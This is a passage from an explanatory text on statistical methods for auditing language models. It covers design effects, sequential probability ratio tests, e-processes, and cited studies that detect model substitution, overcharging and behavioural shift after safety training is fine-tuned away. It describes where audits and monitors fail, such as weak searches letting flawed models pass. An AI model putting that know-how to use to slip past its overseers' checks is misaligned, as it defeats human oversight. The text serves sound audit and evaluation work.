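Clustered standard errors suit large audits with many groups, even when some groups are more internally correlated than others. In simulations with 250 groups, Mandujano Reyes found them 1.4 to 2.1 times as large as uncorrected ones. A hierarchical model, which estimates the variation between groups along with the overall rate, is better for small audits. However, with weakly clustered yes/no data, Mandujano Reyes found that the standard software could estimate the variation between groups as zero, and so wrongly show no clustering. Some hierarchical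 models also measure correlation on a hidden continuous scale, where it is higher than between the yes/no scores, so using that value in the design effect would overcorrect.

### When repeated samples are worth buying

For a fixed number of replies, new prompts always give a more precise average than repeats if ρ is positive. But a good prompt may be expensive, because someone has to write and check it. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) uses the effective sample size to describe such a design, with n tasks and several repeats of each. If a new prompt costs as much as C replies, minimising the variance for a given budget gives

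best m = √(C · (1 − ρ)/ρ).

With C = 20, this is about ten replies per prompt at ρ = 0.171 and one or two at ρ = 0.906. A small pilot with two or three replies per prompt can give a rough estimate of ρ.

Repeated samples are most useful when prompts fail only occasionally and new prompts are scarce. Suppose an auditor has 100 suitable prompts and 0.1% of a model's replies are unsafe overall. In one model, 5% of prompts are risky and each of those fails 2% of the time. Sampling one reply per prompt then has a 9.5% chance of finding an unsafe reply, and sampling 100 replies per prompt has a 99% chance. In another model, one prompt in a thousand fails every time and the others never do. The chance is then 9.5% however many replies the auditor samples per prompt.

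Occasional failures do occur in practice, as Angell and colleagues found when they sampled Llama-3.1-8B many times on each harmful request.

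## Choosing queries as the audit proceeds and stopping early

The methods so far assume that the auditor fixes the queries and their number before the audit begins. But an auditor who gets an odd reply wants to ask more about the same subject, and one who has already seen blatant misbehaviour wants to stop. Doing either can save many queries, but it can also cause false alarms if the threshold was set for a single check after n replies.

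### Why repeated checks raise the false alarm rate

Suppose an auditor tests, at α = 5%, whether a safe model's average score differs from the safe average in either direction. With one check at the end, the false alarm rate is 5%. If the auditor checks ten times at equal intervals and stops at the first significant result, the rate rises to 19%, and with 50 checks it reaches 32%. Each check gives chance variation another opportunity to cross the threshold. Successive checks share most of their data, but checks far apart share little. For example, the average after 100 replies and the average after 10,000 have a correlation of only 0.1. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, point out that an auditor who keeps checking this way forever is certain to flag a safe model.

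Bortolato (2026), in *Betting against the simulator*, repeated a 5% test after every ten observations in two simulations and found false alarm rates of 32% and 39%. Repeated checking also raises the error rate of intervals designed for a fixed sample size. Cortinovis and colleagues computed a 90% interval of this kind for the share of queries that a service passes to a cheaper model. When they recomputed it after each of 300 queries, it missed the true share at some point in up to 70% of runs.

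An auditor who sets the number of checks in advance can keep the overall false-positive rate at 5% by using a stricter threshold at each check. For ten equally spaced checks, that threshold is about 1.1%. Sequential tests don't require the number of checks to be set in advance.

### Wald's sequential test

Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, published in 1945, has two limits instead of one threshold. The auditor adds each reply's log-likelihood ratio to the sum S, as in the fixed-n test, but checks S after every reply. The auditor flags the model if S reaches log A, passes it if S falls to log B, and otherwise sends another query.

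The limits follow from the error rates. Any list of replies that ends in a flag is at least A times as likely from an unsafe model as from a safe one. Adding up the probabilities of all such lists shows that the detection rate is at least A times the false alarm rate. In the same way, the miss rate is at most B times the probability that a safe model passes. If S always landed exactly on a limit, both statements would be equalities, which gives

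A = (1 − miss rate) / α and B = miss rate / (1 − α).

For planned rates of 5% false alarms and 20% misses, A is 0.80/0.05 = 16 and B is 0.20/0.95 = 0.21, so the limits for S are 2.77 and −1.56. The last reply usually pushes S slightly past a limit, so the actual error rates are not exactly the planned ones. The false alarm rate is guaranteed to be at most 1/16, or 6.25%, and is usually below 5%.

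In the first example with three kinds of reply, if the first four replies are plain, S falls to −1.62 and the model passes. If the first two replies are one harmful and one evasive, S rises to 3.51 and the auditor flags the model. A harmful reply alone adds 2.30, which is not quite enough to flag it.

For the normal scores with means of ±0.1, a fixed-n test with these error rates needs 155 replies. Wald's test needs about 73 on average if the model is safe and 104 if it is unsafe, although some audits run past 155. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that, for IID replies, no test with equal or lower error rates needs fewer replies on average, whether the model is safe or unsafe.

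When unsafe replies are rare, stopping early shortens the audits of models that misbehave early, but a verdict of "safe" still takes thousands of queries. A single reply can lower S by at most about ε, so with ε = 0.1% no model can pass before about 1,560 replies. In the example with ordinary, borderline and blatant replies, a model passes after about 3,100 replies if none are blatant, and is flagged if two of the first 1,600 or so are blatant.

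### E-processes

Wald's test assumes that the auditor follows the two limits. With an e-process, the auditor can also stop for some other reason, such as running out of money, or continue after a planned end.

Start with a value of 1 and multiply it by a factor after each reply. The factor may depend on the reply in any way, as long as it is never negative and, for a safe model, averages at most 1 given everything seen before. The likelihood ratio has this property. If "past" covers all earlier queries and replies as well as the query just chosen, the factor for a new reply x is

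E(x) = P1(x | past) / P0(x | past).

For a safe model, the average of E(x) given the past is the sum over x of P0(x | past) · E(x). Each term equals P1(x | past), and these probabilities sum to 1.

The auditor flags the model if the product ever reaches 1/α, which is 20 when α = 5%. Suppose the auditor stops multiplying as soon as the product reaches 20. Over many audits of safe models, the final product still averages at most 1. If it reached 20 in more than 5% of those audits, they alone would push the average above 1. So the probability that the product *ever* reaches 20 for a safe model is at most 5%, however often the auditor checks it. This result is called Ville's inequality.

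Statisticians often describe the product as a gambler's wealth. The gambler bets it on each reply. If the model is safe, the odds are fair, so no betting strategy makes money on average.

In the normal example, an unsafe model's product always reaches 20 eventually, after about 156 replies on average. By comparison, the fixed-n test with 155 replies detects 80% of unsafe models. But with only an upper limit, the audit of a safe model has no set stopping point, and a product that stays low does not establish that the model is safe. The auditor needs a lower limit like Wald's, or a separate test, to pass a model.

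### What replaces independence

The proof requires only that P0(x | past) be the correct distribution of the next reply from a safe model. It does not assume independence, so the auditor can choose each query based on earlier replies. Replies can also influence one another, for instance within a conversation, if P0 takes that into account.

P1 does not have to be correct. A bad guess about how unsafe models behave makes the product grow more slowly, or shrink, but does not cause false alarms. The auditor can also revise P1 during the audit, as long as each factor is fixed before its reply arrives. An average of several e-processes is also an e-process, so an auditor worried about two kinds of misbehaviour can run one product for each and average them.

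Zhou and colleagues use this freedom to search for groups of inputs on which a system fails more often. Their null hypothesis is that the system succeeds at a rate of at least q in every sufficiently large group. Suppose a safe model gives unsafe replies to at most 1% of queries on any topic, and the auditor bets that the chosen topic has a rate of 10%. An unsafe reply then multiplies the product by 10, and a safe one multiplies it by 0.90/0.99 = 0.91. If the true rate is 1% or less, the factor averages at most 1 whichever topic the auditor picks. Two unsafe replies among the first 18 are enough for the product to reach 20.

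They tried this on a language-model system that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. The system agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, with rates ranging from 58% to 100% across categories. An automated auditor that learned from earlier results concentrated on the weakest categories without being told which they were. Across all their experiments, some audits reached a conclusion after about 20 observations. The failures were task errors rather than unsafe behaviour.

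Zhou and colleagues also run a second e-process to decide whether a system passes. It tests the claim that the auditor's own search will find a failure, and it can start only after the auditor has used up a search budget fixed in advance. In their simulations, flawed systems often passed when the search strategy was weak. Those passes were formally correct because the searches found nothing, but a pass means little unless the auditor is good at finding failures. Adaptive queries also don't reflect ordinary use, so if the auditor keeps returning to topics where a model failed, the share of unsafe replies in the audit is not an estimate of the share users will see.

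### A wrong null and repeated prompts

An e-process gives no protection against an incorrect P0. In the earlier case, where exact log-likelihood ratios have a standard deviation of 0.4 and average −0.08 for a safe model, the probability that the product ever reaches 20 is about 4%. If the classifier scores every reply 0.02 too high, that probability rises to about 9%. The error does much less damage here than it does to a fixed-n threshold, because a safe model's sum still falls by 0.06 per reply on average, away from the limit. But if the error exceeds 0.08, the sum rises on average, and a false alarm is certain in a long enough audit.

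When misbehaviour is rare, there is little room for error in estimating r(x). If ε is 1% and the chi-square distance between safe and unsafe replies is 1, a safe model's sum falls by only about 0.00005 per reply. An estimate of r(x) that averages 1.005 instead of 1 over safe replies is enough to cancel that fall.

Treating a repeated prompt as a new one also makes P0 wrong. In the earlier example, unsafe models gave unsafe replies 1% of the time, safe models did so 0.1% of the time, and replies to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.1. Suppose the auditor repeats any prompt that has just produced an unsafe reply and again multiplies by 10 for an unsafe reply and by 0.99 for a safe one. After one unsafe reply, even a safe model has a 10.1% chance of another, so the factor averages

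0.101 × 10 + 0.899 × 0.99 = 1.90.

The bet is no longer fair, and an auditor who keeps repeating the most productive prompts will make many unfair bets. The correct factors for the second reply are 1.08 and 0.99, which average 1.

Safe models vary, so a P0 that describes a typical one is also wrong for the others. If P0 averages over safe models and updates after each reply, the guarantee holds for a randomly chosen safe model, but the auditor needs a varied collection of safe models to construct P0.

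Even a good estimate of P0 weakens the guarantee slightly. For example, *E-valuator* monitors a model's answer step by step by multiplying ratios of a verifier's scores. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) notes that when E-valuator is calibrated on sample data, its limit on false alarms holds only with high probability over the choice of that sample.

### Fair bets from an inaccurate classifier

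If the auditor can get fresh replies from a reference model, the bet can be exactly fair even when the classifier is poor. Bortolato and Cortinovis and colleagues both use this method. For each query, the auditor also draws M replies from the reference model to the same query. A classifier gives every reply a positive score T, and the factor is

E = (M + 1) · T(audited reply) / (sum of T over all M + 1 replies).

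Suppose the audited reply scores 6 and four reference replies score 1, 1, 2 and 2. The factor is 5 × 6/12 = 2.5. If the audited model behaves exactly like the reference, its reply is equally likely to be any of the five. The five shares of the total score add up to 1, so the audited reply's share averages one fifth and the factor averages 1, whatever scores the classifier gives.

In Bortolato's simulations, with a limit meant to give 5% false alarms, using a classifier's estimated ratio directly gave 10%, or 59% when the classifier overfitted. The corrected factor gave 3% in both cases. When the signal is weak, the method keeps a fraction M/(M + 1) of the evidence per query, where M is the number of reference replies, so it keeps half with one reply and 90% with nine.

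This suits an auditor who wants to know whether a service runs the model it advertises, or whether a model has changed since an earlier test. It is less useful for judging a newly trained model, because even a safe one will differ from any reference in harmless ways, and those differences will make the product grow.

### Audits of model identity and billing

Most of the recent sequential audits look for dishonest services, not unsafe behaviour. Cortinovis and colleagues estimated what share of queries a service sends to a cheaper model. They ran one e-process for each possible share from 0% to 100% and discarded a share once its e-process reached 10. The remaining shares form a range that, with at least 90% probability, contains the true share throughout the audit.

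The advertised model was Qwen3 8B and the substitute was Qwen3 1.7B. When 10% of queries went to the substitute, the method ruled out honest service after a median of 16 queries if it estimated likelihood ratios by counting replies, and 17 if it used a neural network. A betting test that only marks each reply as typical or atypical needed a median of 73 or 81, depending on the prompt. When 30% of queries went to the substitute, the medians were 5 for the new method and 21 or 23 for the betting test. The prompts asked for random numbers or digits, on which the two models hardly ever agree, so these figures would be far too optimistic for a subtle difference in behaviour. The method also has little power to detect a third model it was not built to recognise.

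Bortolato used a program to choose among four prompts, which asked for eight random digits, a number, a colour or six coin flips. After each reply, the program calculated how much evidence each prompt had produced per query, added a bonus for prompts it had seldom used, and sent the prompt with the highest total. The program gave every prompt at least a tenth of the queries. This method needed up to 61% fewer queries than choosing prompts at random.

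The advertised model was a small Qwen2.5 model. In some tests, the service sent a share of queries to a compressed version or a smaller model. In another, it answered every query with a "sharpened" version of the advertised model, which gives the most likely replies even more often. The table shows the median number of queries before an alarm when prompts were chosen adaptively.

| Change | Score fitted in advance | Scores learned during the audit |
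|---|---|---|
| Some queries go to another model | 23–50 | 36–218 |
| Every reply comes from the sharpened version | No alarm | 78–130 |

The score fitted in advance was trained on one of the compressed versions. It worked quickly for all the substitutes, but not for a change of a different kind. Averaging its product with that of a learned score was a good compromise. The average detected the sharpened version after 95 queries and was within 16 queries of the faster score in the other cases. At a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%, at most 5.3% of runs ended in a false alarm. When Bortolato compared the service's replies with reference replies to a randomly chosen prompt instead of the same prompt, every run ended in a false alarm.

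Qiu, Artola Velasco and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026), in *Strategic Self-Consistency*, apply the product rule to detecting overcharging. Some services generate several answers to a question, return the most common one and charge for all of them, so they profit from generating more than they need. The auditor calculates a likelihood ratio for each reported sequence of answers, multiplies the ratios across queries, and flags the service when the product reaches 1/α. A single ratio of 1.4 would be unremarkable, but ten of them multiply to about 29. The paper derives this test but does not report how many queries it takes to catch a dishonest service.

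### An audit for changes in behaviour

Richter, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, come closest to a sequential safety audit. They compare a model with an earlier version of itself. Both answer the same prompt, and a behaviour score, such as a rating of how toxic the reply is, gives b for the earlier version and b′ for the current one. The factor is

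1 + φ(b) − φ(b′),

where φ is a small neural network trained on earlier batches to make the product grow. Its outputs stay between −½ and ½, so the factor is always positive. If the scores have the same distribution for both versions, φ(b) and φ(b′) have the same average and the factor averages 1.

Richter and colleagues tested it by fine-tuning three open chat models to remove their safety training, saving ten versions of each along the way. For Llama 3 8B, the test detected even the versions closest to the original almost 80% of the time within 2,000 prompts, and it often detected larger changes within a few hundred. The false alarm rate stayed below 5% for unchanged models, but each model had only 24 runs, so this means at most one false alarm per model.

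The toxicity tests concern unsafe behaviour, but the second case study is about translation quality. Even the toxicity tests don't establish whether a model is safe, because they detect changes in toxicity in either direction. They would flag a model that had become less toxic and pass one that had always been toxic. They also miss any unsafe behaviour that the toxicity score doesn't measure.

To allow for harmless change, the auditor can divide every factor by exp(t), where t is the largest acceptable difference between the averages of φ(b) and φ(b′). The factor then averages at most (1 + t)/exp(t), which is never above 1. Like the allowance for differences in wording, this division subtracts t from the log of the product for every reply, so changes smaller than t stay undetected at any n.

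### When a hundred probes are one trial

Kaur counts a whole red-teaming campaign as a single trial, even if an expert sends a hundred probes and chooses each after reading the last reply. An e-process uses all hundred replies. Both approaches are correct because they start from different probabilities.

The procedure in the earlier example elicits harm from 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. These rates describe whole campaigns, so one failed campaign divides the odds that the model is unsafe by 9. Counting its hundred probes as a hundred failed trials would wrongly divide the odds by 9¹⁰⁰. Kaur considers this the most likely way for an evaluator to misuse the calculation. Evidence about the procedure grows only with new campaigns that start from scratch. Five failed campaigns would divide the odds by about 59,000, or by only 7.6 if the procedure elicited harm from 85% of safe models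 instead of 10%.

An auditor who knows how likely each reply was, given the conversation so far, can learn more from one campaign than whether it succeeded. The probability of a whole transcript is the product of these conditional probabilities, so its likelihood ratio is the product of the ratios for the hundred replies. The transcript is still one observation. It is evidence about this model, but only weak evidence of how the procedure would work on other models or with another operator.

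Campaign outcomes can also serve as the factors of an e-process. With success rates of 90% against unsafe models and 10% against safe ones, a success multiplies the product by 9 and a failure by 1/9, which averages 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 1/9 = 1 for a safe model. Two successes give 81, well above the limit of 20. But the second factor must also average no more than 1 for a safe model, given the result of the first campaign. If the rates mean that campaigns always succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, a second campaign will succeed against any safe model that the first succeeded against, so the second success adds no evidence. The figure of 59,000 also assumes that a new campaign against the same model can turn out differently from the last.
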